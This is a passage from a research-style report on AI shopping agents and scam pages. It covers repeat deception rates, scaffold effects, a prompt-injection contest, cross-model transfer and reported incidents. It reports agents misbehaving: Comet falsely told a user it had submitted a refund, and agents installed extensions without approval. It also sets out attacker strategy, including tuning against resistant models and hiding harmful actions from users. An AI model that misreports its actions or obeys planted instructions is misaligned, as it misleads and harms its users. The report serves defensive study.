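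Based on these figures, a scammer who released only pages that had passed one test would defraud agents nearly three times as often per visit as one who skipped the test. More than a quarter of agents would still reject the page, which contradicts Guardio's statement that a working version works on everyone. The figures do support the weaker claim that testing makes a scam more effective.

The estimate pools three models and covers only pages that nobody tuned. Tuning could raise or lower the repeat rate. Each revision removes something the agent objected to, which should make the page more reliable. But a scammer who stops at the first success may have succeeded by luck. In *ScamWorld*, about one in fourteen of the scams that an agent had rejected succeeded on the second run, and someone who tries dozens of versions has dozens of chances to get a lucky success. The scammer can check for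 this by testing the successful version several more times, which costs little.

Much of the consistency seems to come from the pages. Of the 363 sites, 186 fooled none of the six models and 13 fooled all of them. The most successful fifth of the sites accounted for 67% of the failures. These sites looked like ordinary shops or services and asked for an ordinary payment.

Hiding a site's address from the agent raised the deception rate by only two percentage points. Cuvin and colleagues found that the address also made little difference to the model GLM-4.5V, which was deceived by 65% to 67% of their manipulative pages whether the address looked ordinary, random or openly malicious. Both results suggest that a page keeps most of its effect on agents when a scammer moves it to a new address.

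A 2026 prompt-injection competition directly measured whether the same attack works repeatedly, but those attacks planted instructions for the agent instead of misleading it about a seller.

### One model in different scaffolds

Experiments on dark patterns, page designs that steer visitors into choices they didn't intend, show how much the scaffold matters. Many dark patterns appear on legitimate sites, so these experiments don't measure fraud directly. Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, built an imitation shop, news site, streaming service and health portal. They added dark patterns such as a warranty that the shop puts in the cart without asking. They then ran six agents, all using OpenAI's GPT-4o, three times through 88 scenarios, each containing one dark pattern.

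The agents fell for the dark patterns between 12% and 72% of the time, although the model was the same. Part of the gap comes from incompetence. An agent that gets stuck before the checkout never buys the unwanted warranty, and Agent-E, the agent with the lowest rate, failed 70% of its tasks. Counting only the tasks that each agent completed gives a fairer comparison:

| Agent, all on GPT-4o | Fell for the dark pattern | Completed the task | Fell for it, among completed tasks |
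|---|---|---|---|
| Skyvern | 72% | 56% | 72% |
| Browser Use | 69% | 60% | 77% |
| DoBrowser | 46% | 46% | 64% |
| VisualWebArena | 31% | 19% | 31% |
| WebArena | 15% | 23% | 22% |
| Agent-E | 12% | 30% | 28% |

The range is still 22% to 77%, though the weaker agents may have completed mostly easier tasks. Changing the model made less difference. Ersoy and colleagues tried three models in three of the scaffolds, and the average rates were 51% for GPT-4o, 54% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 66% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models are now old, but the experiment's design matters more here because it separates the model's effect from that of the software around it.

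Guo and colleagues found a mechanism for such differences. They inserted dark patterns into 55 real websites as the pages loaded, and ran Claude Sonnet 4 both in Browser Use and in Anthropic's own scaffold. The model avoided 47% of advertisements disguised as ordinary buttons in Browser Use and 84% in Anthropic's scaffold. It avoided 93% of pop-up advertisements in Browser Use but only 66% in Anthropic's scaffold.

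The likely reason is that Browser Use draws boxes around the things an agent can click. The box around a fake checkout button can leave out the small "Advertisement" label above it, while the box around a faint close button makes a pop-up easier to dismiss. Anthropic's scaffold sends only a plain screenshot. Each type had only about 30 tasks, and the differences were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the mechanism is better supported than the exact figures.

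Cuvin and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that the model matters far more than the scaffold. Their main experiment can't settle the question because it never changed the scaffold while keeping the model the same. Four models in one scaffold fell for 71% to 79% of the dark patterns, and two separate agents, which also used different models, fell for 60% and 68%. In a smaller test that did keep the model the same, GLM-4.5V fell for 45% when it received the page's accessibility tree and 65% when it received a screenshot with numbered labels. That 20-point gap is evidence against their conclusion.

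The length of a model's reasoning can matter as much. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell for under 40% of the dark patterns with a small reasoning allowance and 71% with a large one. In one task, the model with the small allowance dismissed a pop-up for an air fryer as marketing. With the larger allowance it also closed the pop-up, but later recalled the advertisement as a possible sign of quality and chose that air fryer. OpenAI's o3 barely changed, falling for between 67% and 70% at every setting.

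These differences make Guardio's claim about users of the same agent safer than its claim about everyone who relies on the same model.

These experiments repeated their tasks but didn't report how consistently each page fooled the same agent. Ersoy and colleagues pooled their three runs. Cuvin and colleagues ran every task ten times and gave a margin of error for each rate, which they attributed to the randomness of the agents. But they calculated the margin as √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the rate and *n* the number of attempts. For a given rate, this formula gives the same margin whether an agent responds identically to a page ten times or differently each time. They did note that models trained to reason at length, such as o3, either avoided the manipulation altogether or fell for it strongly, a pattern that would suit a scammer who tests pages in advance.

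### How much people vary

Both Cuvin and colleagues and Guo and colleagues showed people the same pages as the agents. The people did about equally well in the two studies, and the agents did not:

| Study | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Cuvin and colleagues | fell for 31% | fell for 60% to 79% |
| Guo and colleagues | fell for 33% | fell for 32% to 38% |

GPT-5 was tested in both studies and fell for 71% of the dark patterns in one and 32% in the other. The studies used different pages and scaffolds, so it isn't clear which caused the gap. Either way, there is no general answer to whether agents are easier to deceive than people.

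People were more alike in what fooled them than Guardio's argument assumes, especially when a design worked by escaping notice. In the study by Guo and colleagues, 82% of people missed a fee hidden behind a link, while nobody fell for a button that was merely more prominent than the alternative. Both people and agents did worst with hidden information, options ticked in advance and confusing wording. A rough calculation from the rates for the nine types of dark pattern gives a *ρ* of about 0.3 for the people and nearly 0.5 for the GPT-5 agent.

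That study had only 29 participants, with a median age of 25, and all of them shopped online at least weekly. Guo and colleagues cite earlier research in which older and less educated people were more susceptible, so susceptibility would vary more in a sample of the whole population.

Phishing studies inside large organisations cover far more people. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2022), in *Phishing in Organizations*, sent simulated phishing emails to more than 14,000 employees of one company over 15 months. About a third clicked on at least one, and about a quarter then did something dangerous, such as entering a password. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, ran ten simulated campaigns over eight months on more than 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system. By the end, more than half had clicked at least one link.

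In the hospital study, fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a request to update an Outlook password, while about 31% clicked on a supposed change to the holiday policy. If every lure's rate fell between those two, *ρ* for two recipients of the same email could not have exceeded about 0.19. The estimate for agents on scam sites is 0.64. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because clicking a link is a smaller mistake than paying a fake shop, but failures seem to be much more correlated among copies of one model than among colleagues.

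Even the best lure fails to fool most people who receive it. Seven in ten hospital employees ignored the email about holidays, and it took a series of different lures to catch half of the workforce. The estimate from *ScamWorld* suggests that a single page that has already fooled an AI agent could fool most copies of that agent that visit it, provided they run in the same scaffold and no one has told them to watch for scams.

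People are also harder to correct. Lain and colleagues found that training employees when they fell for a simulated email didn't make them more resistant, and in the hospital study trained staff did only slightly better than untrained staff. Warnings on suspicious emails did help in the company study, much as a warning in the request helped the agents.

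## Experiments across models: whether a page that fools one fools others

A page tuned against one model is worth far more to a scammer if it also fools agents that run on other models. Suppose 1,000 agents visit a page, 100 of them run on the model it was tuned against, and it fools half of those. If it fools no others, the total is 50. If it also fools 44% of the other 900, the total is 446, nearly as many as the 500 it would fool if every agent ran on the targeted model. At that rate, it would hardly matter how users were divided among vendors.

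None of the available experiments tuned a fake shop against one vendor's model and then showed it to other vendors' models. The closest evidence comes from untuned scam sites, tuned planted instructions, and tests of whether different models make the same mistakes.

### Six vendors' models on the same scam sites

*ScamWorld* tested six models, each from a different developer, on 363 sites. Of these, 186 fooled none of the models and 13 fooled all six. If the models had failed independently, about 80 sites would have fooled none of them, and there would have been only a 3% chance that even one site fooled all six.

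These totals also allow an estimate of how often a site that fools one model fools others. Because two thirds of the failures were on a fifth of the sites, when one model fell for a site, on average between 50% and 60% of the other five must have fallen for it too. If failures were independent, the figure would have been about 22%. A model that fell for a site once fell for it again about 73% of the time. An ordinary scam page that has fooled one vendor's model is therefore more than twice as likely as an untested page to fool another vendor's, but it is even more likely to fool the same model again.

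That corresponds to a correlation *ρ* of roughly 0.4 between vendors and 0.64 between copies of one model. Begin and colleagues found 0.40 and 0.68 when they asked small open models trivia questions. The tasks differ so much that the match may be a coincidence, but in both cases changing vendor seems to reduce the correlation by less than half.

Some overlap would exist even if the models had nothing in common. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI systems that write and check software, uses an older result about programs that separate teams write to the same specification. The programs tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are hard for everyone. If each model's chance of falling for a scam varies from site to site, then

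chance that both fall = (average rate of A) × (average rate of B) + covariance

The covariance measures how much the two models' chances of being fooled rise and fall together. Suppose half of all sites fool each model 40% of the time and the other half fool each model 4% of the time. The average rate is 22%, but a site that has fooled one model fools the other 37% of the time, even though the models have no connection. A bigger gap between convincing and unconvincing sites could account for all the overlap in *ScamWorld*.

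A tuned page should work on many models if it is simply convincing, but on only one if it exploits a quirk of that model. *ScamWorld* has signs of both, since on 105 tasks the models' outputs included the same concern about a site but their decisions differed.

### A contest to break 13 models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence of what happens when people tune planted instructions. It reports on a public contest that the security company Gray Swan AI hosted, with support from AI vendors and the British government's AI Security Institute. In each of 41 scenarios, an agent had an ordinary task, such as sorting email or fixing a bug, and participants controlled one piece of the content it would read. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took a specified harmful action and gave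 the user no sign of it in its final reply.

The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Every model was vulnerable to some attacks, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main rounds, attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes accumulated at a fairly steady pace for every model, so by the end participants did not seem to be running out of weaknesses to exploit, even in the most resistant one.

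A model's skill at other tasks was a poor predictor of its resistance to attacks. Among the 13 models, those with higher scores on a test of graduate-level science were fooled slightly less often, but the relationship was weak enough that it could have been due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 had similar scores, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often. Dziemian and colleagues concluded that a model's family and training mattered more than its general ability.

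Eight scenarios most closely resembled browser use because the agent worked from screenshots with a mouse and keyboard. Attacks succeeded 3.1% of the time in these scenarios, compared with 4.8% when agents used other software tools and 2.5% when they wrote code. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate rose to 16.2%, and Opus 4.5's to 1.1%.

Vendors' models also differed widely in the more recent *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of planted instructions. Attacks compromised 41.9% of runs on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the highest rate of any model, and 8.4% on Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku's resistance came with a loss of usefulness, as it completed 53% of its tasks under attack and 75% otherwise. A user who changes vendor may therefore be much better or much worse protected, whether or not the two models share weaknesses.

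### Attacks on strong models worked on weak ones

The organisers then tested transfer directly. They selected 2,679 successful attacks, at most nine for each pairing of model and scenario, and ran each one against all 13 models and two others. The results depended heavily on which model an attack had originally broken:

| Model the attacks had broken | Number of attacks | Success on other models | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 |
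|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | 44% to 81% | at least half, on rerun |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | 12% to 69% | at least 12% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | over 10% on all but Opus 4.5 | 1% to 5% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 25% to 64% on other weak models, 1% on Sonnet 4.5 | 0% |

The 44 attacks that broke the strongest model worked on at least 44% of tries against each of the others. Attacks that broke Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest, worked on other weak models but almost never on Claude. The organisers published 95 attacks that broke Qwen but failed against every commercial model with private weights.

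The whole set worked on Opus 4.5 only 2.5% of the time, or about 67 times. At least 22 of those successes must have come from attacks that had already broken Opus, so attacks that had broken some other model account for no more than about 1.7 of the 2.5 percentage points. Attacks built for other models therefore rarely worked on Opus, though users of other models were poorly protected from attacks built for Opus.

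Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack must exploit something basic in how models follow instructions to get past strong safety training, and that most models share this weakness. Another possibility is that the few scenarios where attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded were the easiest to attack on any model. The 44 successful attacks would then transfer well because of their scenarios. With so few attacks, each percentage could also be off by about 15 points, but the same pattern holds for Sonnet and, less clearly, for the GPT models and Grok, so pure chance is unlikely.

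Attacks may also transfer better between models from the same vendor. Sonnet's attacks were the only ones from another model to succeed more than 10% of the time on Opus, although the GPT models were also hard to break. But attacks from Haiku, the third Claude model in the contest, stayed below 10% on Opus, so a shared vendor doesn't guarantee shared weaknesses.

One group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. For most attacks, success on one model is evidence that they will work on similar models, but a few work largely regardless of vendor.

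Replacing a model with its successor also helped. The selected attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro, which wasn't in the contest. That is a large improvement, but some attacks still worked on a model that nobody had built them for.

### Reruns and the price of a transferable attack

The organisers also reran each selected attack on the model it had originally broken. Attacks on the Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time, about as often as attacks on weaker models. Users of these harder-to-fool models would meet fewer working attacks, but those attacks would be about as likely to work again.

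This supports the probability models, in which testing helps most when untested pages seldom work. Attempts on Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5% of the time, but an attack that had already succeeded once succeeded again at least 50% of the time, which is at least 100 times as often. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same rerun rate would be about a sixfold increase. The rerun figures may understate how often a scam would work, because an attack counted as a failure if the agent took the harmful action and then told the user, even though a fake shop would already have the money by then.

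A scammer can therefore choose which model to practise on. Breaking Opus 4.5 took about 17 times as many attempts as breaking Gemini 2.5 Pro, but attacks that worked on Opus mostly worked on other models too. If each attempt cost $1, the extra 188 attempts would cost $188, which two more victims at $100 each would cover. For a page with any real traffic, the most resistant model would often be the best one to practise on, even if few people used it.

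### Planted instructions and fake shops

Several features of the contest probably exaggerate the danger. Participants could read the agent's whole conversation before writing the attack, and they knew the exact action they had to cause. A scammer usually doesn't know what a visiting agent's user has asked for. The organisers also asked vendors to switch off the filters that normally screen agents' input and output, and most models ran without extended reasoning. Reasoning seemed to help Kimi K2, the one model they tried both ways, as selected attacks worked on it 30% of the time with reasoning and 35% without. Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn.

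The transfer rates are also harder to interpret because participants could take an attack that worked on one model and adapt it for the next, so some attacks credited to one model may already have been adapted to several. The 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the activity, so the results partly reflect their habits. The organisers ran each attack only once per model. The models date from late 2025, and vendors have since released newer ones.

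The biggest limitation is that the contest's attacks were injections. A model that resists planted instructions may still misjudge a seller, so the ranking of models may not hold for scams.

How an attack is made also affects how well it transfers to other models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) used software to optimise short strings of text against a small Qwen model, then tried them on seven other models. The strings succeeded about 25% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen models but largely failed on other families, apart from one version that succeeded 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Strings like these exploit details of how one family processes text. The contest's attacks were mostly human-written language, and a tuned page is closer to that because each revision makes it more persuasive to a reader.

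Even if a page fools only one model, the system that produced it might be able to produce pages that fool others. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) trained an AI attacker against one leading model and found that it could also produce working attacks on models it had not trained against.

### Models that choose the same wrong answer

There is much more data on whether models make the same mistakes in general. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. In a larger set of 349 open models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guesses.

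Their regression separates the company's influence from other factors. In the larger set, two models of average accuracy from different companies and with different designs agreed about 40% of the time when both were wrong. Coming from the same company added 7 percentage points, and having the same design added 8. In the smaller set, coming from the same company added only 2 points, but accuracy mattered more. Two models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often. Most of the agreement was therefore present even between models from different companies, and it was greatest among the most accurate models, which people are most likely to trust with a purchase.

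Models from different companies can make many of the same mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, which were about 22% of all the questions. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

The measure records whether two models make the same choice when both are wrong, but it is a poor guide to how often both are wrong. That frequency is what matters on a scam page, because there is usually only one harmful action. Some wrong answers are also more tempting than others, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, so two unrelated models might both choose the tempting one.

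Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for the agreement that accuracy produces by itself. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. Their basic correction is

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The result is 0 for models that agree no more than their accuracy would predict and 1 for models that always agree. It equals *ρ* when the outcome is yes-or-no, such as paying a fake shop, and the two models fail equally often. Goel and colleagues extended it to distinguish different wrong answers and to use the probability a model gives each option. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. Mistakes overlapped more in the more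 accurate groups.

The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, as browser agents are. Question difficulty explained little of it, and it also held for models built on a different architecture. But both studies used multiple-choice tests, and neither can show what causes the overlap.

Shared training data is a likely reason that models fail on the same pages, since it made failures overlap more in tests by Bommasani and colleagues. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) gives a theoretical account of when extra models help. If a model errs on an input because of random choices during training, retraining on the same data with different random choices may correct the error. But if the data contain nothing that would teach the right answer, every model trained on them may fail on that input.

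If a new kind of scam makes up one in 10,000 examples on average, and several models learn from the same 10,000 examples, there is a 37% chance that the data contain no example of it. With 50,000 examples, the chance drops to 0.7%. Real training sets are far larger and vendors' data only partly overlap, but a scam could still be too new to appear in any vendor's data.

Kim and colleagues also tested how much a mix of models helps by simulating 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of job applicants. If all 20 used the same model, they would choose the same people and 75% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a model chosen at random, about 20% still got none, though some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable. If employers had picked applicants independently at random, the figure would have been 0.3%. Giving employers different models from a single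 company worked nearly as well as a random mix, so in this test having several vendors added relatively little.

### Counting the attacks that break a whole pool

A transfer rate describes one attack and one other model. It does not show how many different attacks it would take to break most of the models people use. To measure this, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) propose systemic adversarial robustness in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*. It is the smallest number of distinct attacks that together break a given share of a pool of models, divided by the number of models in the pool. A low value means the models share weaknesses.

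Take six models, A to F, and three possible attacks:

| Attack | Models it breaks |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D |
| 2 | A, B, E |
| 3 | C, D, F |

One attack breaks four of the six models, so the systemic robustness for two thirds of the pool is 1/6, or 0.17. Breaking all six takes two attacks, numbers 2 and 3, which gives 2/6, or 0.33. If each attack broke only one model, breaking all six would take six attacks, and the value would be 1. If a single attack broke every model, the value would be 0.17 for any share. Someone who tested the models one at a time would find that each can be broken in all of these pools, but would miss the difference in how many attacks it takes.

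Finding the true minimum is impractical for large pools, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues search step by step. They look for an attack that breaks as many models as possible, set those models aside, and repeat with the rest. In the example, this method picks attack 1 first and then needs both of the others, so it uses three attacks when two would be enough. It can therefore overestimate how robust a pool is. It will also overestimate robustness if the search misses an attack that exists, and that error can't be bounded in general.

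Systemic robustness can be low even when each model is hard to fool. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers trained 20 different image classifiers to recognise handwritten digits, then trained them further on labels from a single "teacher" model. Each classifier remained about as hard to fool as before, but fooling 85% of them took noticeably fewer distinct attacks.

### What distillation did to the count

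The researchers then did the same with language models. They compared two pools before and after distillation on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and again after further distillation on outputs attributed to Claude Opus. The larger pool had eight models from five developers, and the smaller had five of Alibaba's Qwen models and one of Meta's Llama models. The table gives the average number of distinct attacks needed:

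| Pool and share to break | Original models | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models, all | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |
| Eight models, half | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Six models, all | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Six models, half | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

Over both rounds, distillation reduced the number needed to break every model by 29% in one pool and 47% in the other. The first round accounted for most of the reduction in the larger pool and the second for most of it in the smaller, so neither teacher was consistently worse.

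The rows for half the pool are more relevant to fraud, because a scammer doesn't need to defraud users of every model. Before any distillation, two attacks were enough, on average, to break half of a pool of models from five developers. The models' vulnerabilities therefore already overlapped, and distillation increased that overlap.

These attacks tried to make models comply with harmful requests, such as requests for dangerous information, so they tested whether models would refuse, not how well they judge sellers. The models were small and open, and the attack software could read each model's probabilities for the next word, which a scammer targeting a commercial agent usually can't. The models always gave their most likely answer, so the experiment left out the randomness that makes real agents inconsistent.

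Some of the decline may also come from the extra training itself, regardless of whether the models shared a teacher. Further training of any kind can weaken a model's refusals, and a model that is easier to break by itself is easier to include in a joint attack. In a third pool of ten small models, individual robustness fell by 5.3% after distillation, while the systemic measure fell by 15%. Shared vulnerability therefore seems to have grown faster than individual vulnerability, but a cleaner test would have compared models that shared a teacher with models that each had a different one.

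The experiment measured how much the students came to share with one another. It didn't test whether an attack on the teacher also works on a student, so it doesn't show whether a page tuned against Gemini would also fool Siri. On this evidence, the users with the most reason for concern are those of two products whose models both learned from a third.

### Whether another vendor means other weaknesses

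Models from different vendors have somewhat different weaknesses, but the differences protect users far less than the number of vendors suggests. The *ScamWorld* estimates allow a rough calculation. Suppose a scammer tests ordinary pages on one model, releases one that worked, and gets 10,000 visits from agents. If every agent runs on that model, the page fools about 7,300 of them. If the agents are spread evenly over six vendors, it fools between about 5,400 and 6,200. An untested page would fool about 2,200. Using six vendors instead of one therefore prevents roughly a fifth of the losses, but the tested page still fools more than twice as many agents as an untested one.

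Tuning could move that figure either way. If the scammer tunes the page on a resistant model, the contest suggests that it will keep most of its effect on other models. If the scammer tunes it on the easiest model to fool, the page may fail on the best-defended agents. Users of those agents will be safer because their agents are harder to fool, and they would have been protected from that page even if everyone used the same equally resistant model.

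Ghanem lists six things that two AI systems can share: training data, model ancestry, training procedure and vendor, surrounding software, the method of checking, and what they check against. Switching vendors changes the training procedure and part of the model ancestry. Two shopping agents from rival companies may still have learned from much of the same web text, and both may judge a shop only by what its own page displays, as Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Flash did in *ScamWorld*.

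Ghanem therefore argues that people should measure independence for each pair of systems instead of inferring it from who made them. His measure divides how often two systems fail together by how often they would if their failures were independent. The ratio is about 2.5 for the six models in *ScamWorld*. A ratio of 1 would mean that a scam that fooled one vendor's model was no more likely than other scams to fool another vendor's. Shoppers can't look up this ratio for two agents, but anyone who can run both on the same few hundred scam pages could calculate it.

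## Demonstrations and reported cases on deployed products

Security researchers have shown that Comet will sometimes pay a fake shop or give a password to a scam page. Criminals' fake shops have also reached real customers through AI assistants, but in the reported cases the customers placed the orders themselves. No published report confirms that one page defrauded many users of the same agent.

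### Untuned scams on Comet

In August 2025, Guardio tried three scams on Comet without tuning any of them. In one, it used a website-building tool to create a fake Walmart shop from a single prompt, then asked Comet to buy an Apple Watch there. Comet completed the order in some runs but not others, and Guardio doesn't say how many of each, so the test gives no deception rate. Google Safe Browsing was active in Comet but didn't block the shop, which is unsurprising for such a new site.

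In a banking test, the researchers posed as an investment manager at Wells Fargo and sent an email from a newly created address. The email linked to a real phishing page that criminals had kept online for several days. Comet listed the email as a task from the bank, opened the link without checking it, asked the user to enter their login details and helped fill in the form. The user still had to supply the password, but had no reason to look at the sender's address because Comet had already treated the message as genuine.

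In the remaining test, the user received a fake message from a doctor's office and asked Comet to deal with it. The message linked to a page with instructions invisible to people, which led Comet to click a button that downloaded a file. Guardio used a harmless file and stopped there, so the test doesn't show whether a malicious one would have run.

Nobody outside the company was exposed to these tests, and nobody lost money. They show that scams built for people can work on a commercial agent, at least sometimes, but they give no evidence about scams tuned to one model.

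### The refund page that Comet accepted

In March 2026, Guardio tested tuning with a refund scam, in which the victim receives an invoice for something they don't remember buying and asks Comet to log in to the seller's site and request a refund. Guardio's software tried successive versions of a fake pet shop's login page. Comet rejected the first three. It logged in on the fourth and told the user it had submitted the refund form, although the page had no such form. The run took less than four minutes.

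Untuned phishing pages rarely worked in *ScamWorld*, but Guardio's run suggests that tuning can make a phishing page work on at least one commercial agent. The run started from a deliberately crude page, so a scammer with a better first draft might need fewer rounds of tuning, though a more resistant agent might require many more.

A single success could also be luck. In *ScamWorld*, about one in fourteen scams that an agent had rejected worked on a second run. At that rate, three further visits to an unchanged page would produce at least one success about 20% of the time. Comet's warning became calmer and more specific after the first revision, which makes luck less likely. But Guardio doesn't report showing the accepted page to Comet again, so the repeat rate is unknown.

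Guardio also used the same request every time. Comet might have warned someone who asked whether the invoice was genuine. The conclusion that the page would work on everyone with the same agent is therefore an inference from one product and one request. The Hacker News repeated it as fact, without mentioning any test on a second user.

### What the person still has to do

In Guardio's scenarios, a person usually makes a mistake before the agent does. The Apple Watch buyer has already reached the fake shop, for example through a misleading advertisement. The patient has passed on a fake message from a doctor, and the pet shop's victim has asked for a refund because of a false invoice. Comet found the scam page on its own only in the banking test, and there the person had to provide the password.

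People differ in whether they fall for a fake invoice, so a scam that starts with one still works on only some of them. If one recipient in a hundred responds by asking an agent for a refund, even a page that deceives every agent can defraud at most 1% of recipients. Using an agent does remove a later chance to notice the fraud, because the person no longer looks at the login page themselves.

Attacks that use planted instructions can require less of the user. The Hacker News describes demonstrations by two other security firms, both on Comet. Trail of Bits extracted private information from services such as Gmail when the user asked for a summary of a page the attacker controlled. Zenity Labs hid instructions in meeting invitations, which made Comet send files from the user's computer to an outside server. A variant could take over the user's 1Password account if the password manager's extension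 was installed and unlocked. People ordinarily ask for summaries and accept meetings, so these attacks are closer to the scam Guardio describes, which depends only on the agent. Perplexity has since fixed the problems Zenity reported. Neither firm's attack is evidence about fake shops, and the article doesn't report how consistently either one worked.

### Fake shops in assistants' answers

The best-documented case from real use involves Russell & Bromley, a British shoe and handbag retailer that lost its own website after it went into administration in January 2026 and the clothing chain Next took it over. Customers kept looking for the site, and by June ChatGPT was linking to copies of it, according to TechSpot's *PSA*, which relays findings by the scam-checking service Ask Silver. Some copies offered discounts of up to 80%. They accepted orders, delivered nothing and stole the buyers'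 payment details. ChatGPT also linked to a copy of the home furnishings retailer Dunelm's site.

Landymore noted in *ChatGPT Caught Recommending “Products” That Are Just Scams* that the fake shops came up in response to a simple request for popular Russell & Bromley purses and bags. Anyone who asked something similar could have received the same links. But the people exposed were shoppers who followed a link and entered their own card details, and no agent is known to have bought anything from these sites.

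Nobody has published a total for the losses. The closest figure comes from *‘Poisoned’ AI models recommending scam websites to consumers*, a statement by National Trading Standards, which coordinates consumer protection in England and Wales. It says the copied sites were receiving hundreds of visitors a day through AI recommendations. In the earlier break-even example, 17 visits by agents running on the targeted model were enough to recover $500 spent on tuning. If a few percent of the fake shops' visitors had been agents, the shops would have had 17 agent visits within days.

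National Trading Standards and Ask Silver suspect that criminals "poisoned" ChatGPT's model by placing malicious documents in its training data. Their evidence is research showing that a small number of documents can do this to a large model, which doesn't establish that it happened here. TechSpot reported that a ChatGPT spokesperson said the sites had been removed from its search index, which suggests that they reached ChatGPT through search instead. The timing also fits search better, since scammers had only a few months after January to get pages about a newly vacant brand into a model's training data, but a search engine can add a new page quickly.

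In *I got scammed out of $150 shopping via ChatGPT*, published in Tom's Guide, journalist Amanda Caswell describes ordering a swimsuit and shorts from a website that ChatGPT had recommended and that she took to be a well-known brand's official site. Nothing arrived, and the real company had no record of the order. The article is not entirely consistent, since it later calls the store legitimate. OpenAI replied that it knew of "a small number of potentially deceptive sites" in ChatGPT's shopping results and had acted on those it had identified. It did not say how many users had visited them.

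Perplexity also recommended a fake Stussy shop, calling it "the best starting point for guaranteed authentic items", according to CBS News. The example comes from Podqi, a firm that monitors intellectual property infringement. Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy particular brands and found that more than 18% of the answers drew on a fake, infringing or invalid website. This category is wider than fraud, since a shop selling counterfeits may still deliver something. Podqi asked the questions itself, so the result shows what users could have seen, and CBS News reports no purchases or losses.

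In June 2026 the internet security company Netcraft asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity how to reach the login pages of large banks and retailers. *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* (Netcraft, 2026) reports that 1.7% of the 2,905 answers, or about 49, contained a malicious link. Perplexity had the most. In one answer, Copilot's first link was a phishing page imitating Wells Fargo.

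Different models made the same kind of mistake in both tests. Star.gr's Greek report *On Line Aγορές* also found that ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity all sent shoppers to doubtful shops, some of which posed as businesses that had closed. Netcraft attributes the bad links to how these products search the live web, where they have to judge new pages quickly with little information. Products can make these mistakes without a model monoculture.

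In February 2026 a technology journalist published, as a harmless prank, a page on his own website claiming that he was the best in his profession at eating hot dogs. Netcraft reports that several major AI search products repeated the claim, so one page misinformed users of several vendors at once, although it did not affect their money. Netcraft also cites a Fudan University study, which found that AI search engines filter out 99.78% of traditional search spam, but that content designed for AI search doubles the rate at which manipulated material reaches the answers. Scammers may therefore gain more from adapting a page to the search stage than to the model that decides whether to buy.

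### Extensions that agents downloaded

The clearest case of agents in real use taking a harmful step exposed users' data. Microsoft investigated browser extensions, small programs that add features to a browser, that imitated legitimate AI assistants. The extensions recorded the addresses of nearly every page a user visited and parts of the user's conversations with ChatGPT and DeepSeek. Users could decline the data collection, but later updates switched it back on.

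The extensions were reportedly installed about 900,000 times, and Microsoft's security software detected activity at more than 20,000 organisations. Microsoft also observed agentic browsers downloading the extensions without explicit user approval, which it attributes to the extensions' convincing names and descriptions. It doesn't say how often this happened or which browsers were involved. People presumably installed most of the 900,000 copies themselves, so the total can't be treated as a count of deceived agents. Microsoft doesn't estimate what the stolen data was worth.

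The victims had the Chrome Web Store in common. A single listing there served both Chrome and Edge, so the attackers didn't need a separate version for each browser. The agents may also have shared a model, but Microsoft's account doesn't depend on that. The attackers copied the appearance of a real extension to attract people, so they probably didn't tune the listing to agents.

### Scans for planted instructions

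A fake shop tuned to an agent may look like any other fake shop. Planted instructions are easier to search for because many contain recognisable phrases addressed to an AI system. Three research teams published large-scale searches for them in 2026. Google and a group of academics each searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and the security company Palo Alto Networks searched data from its own products.

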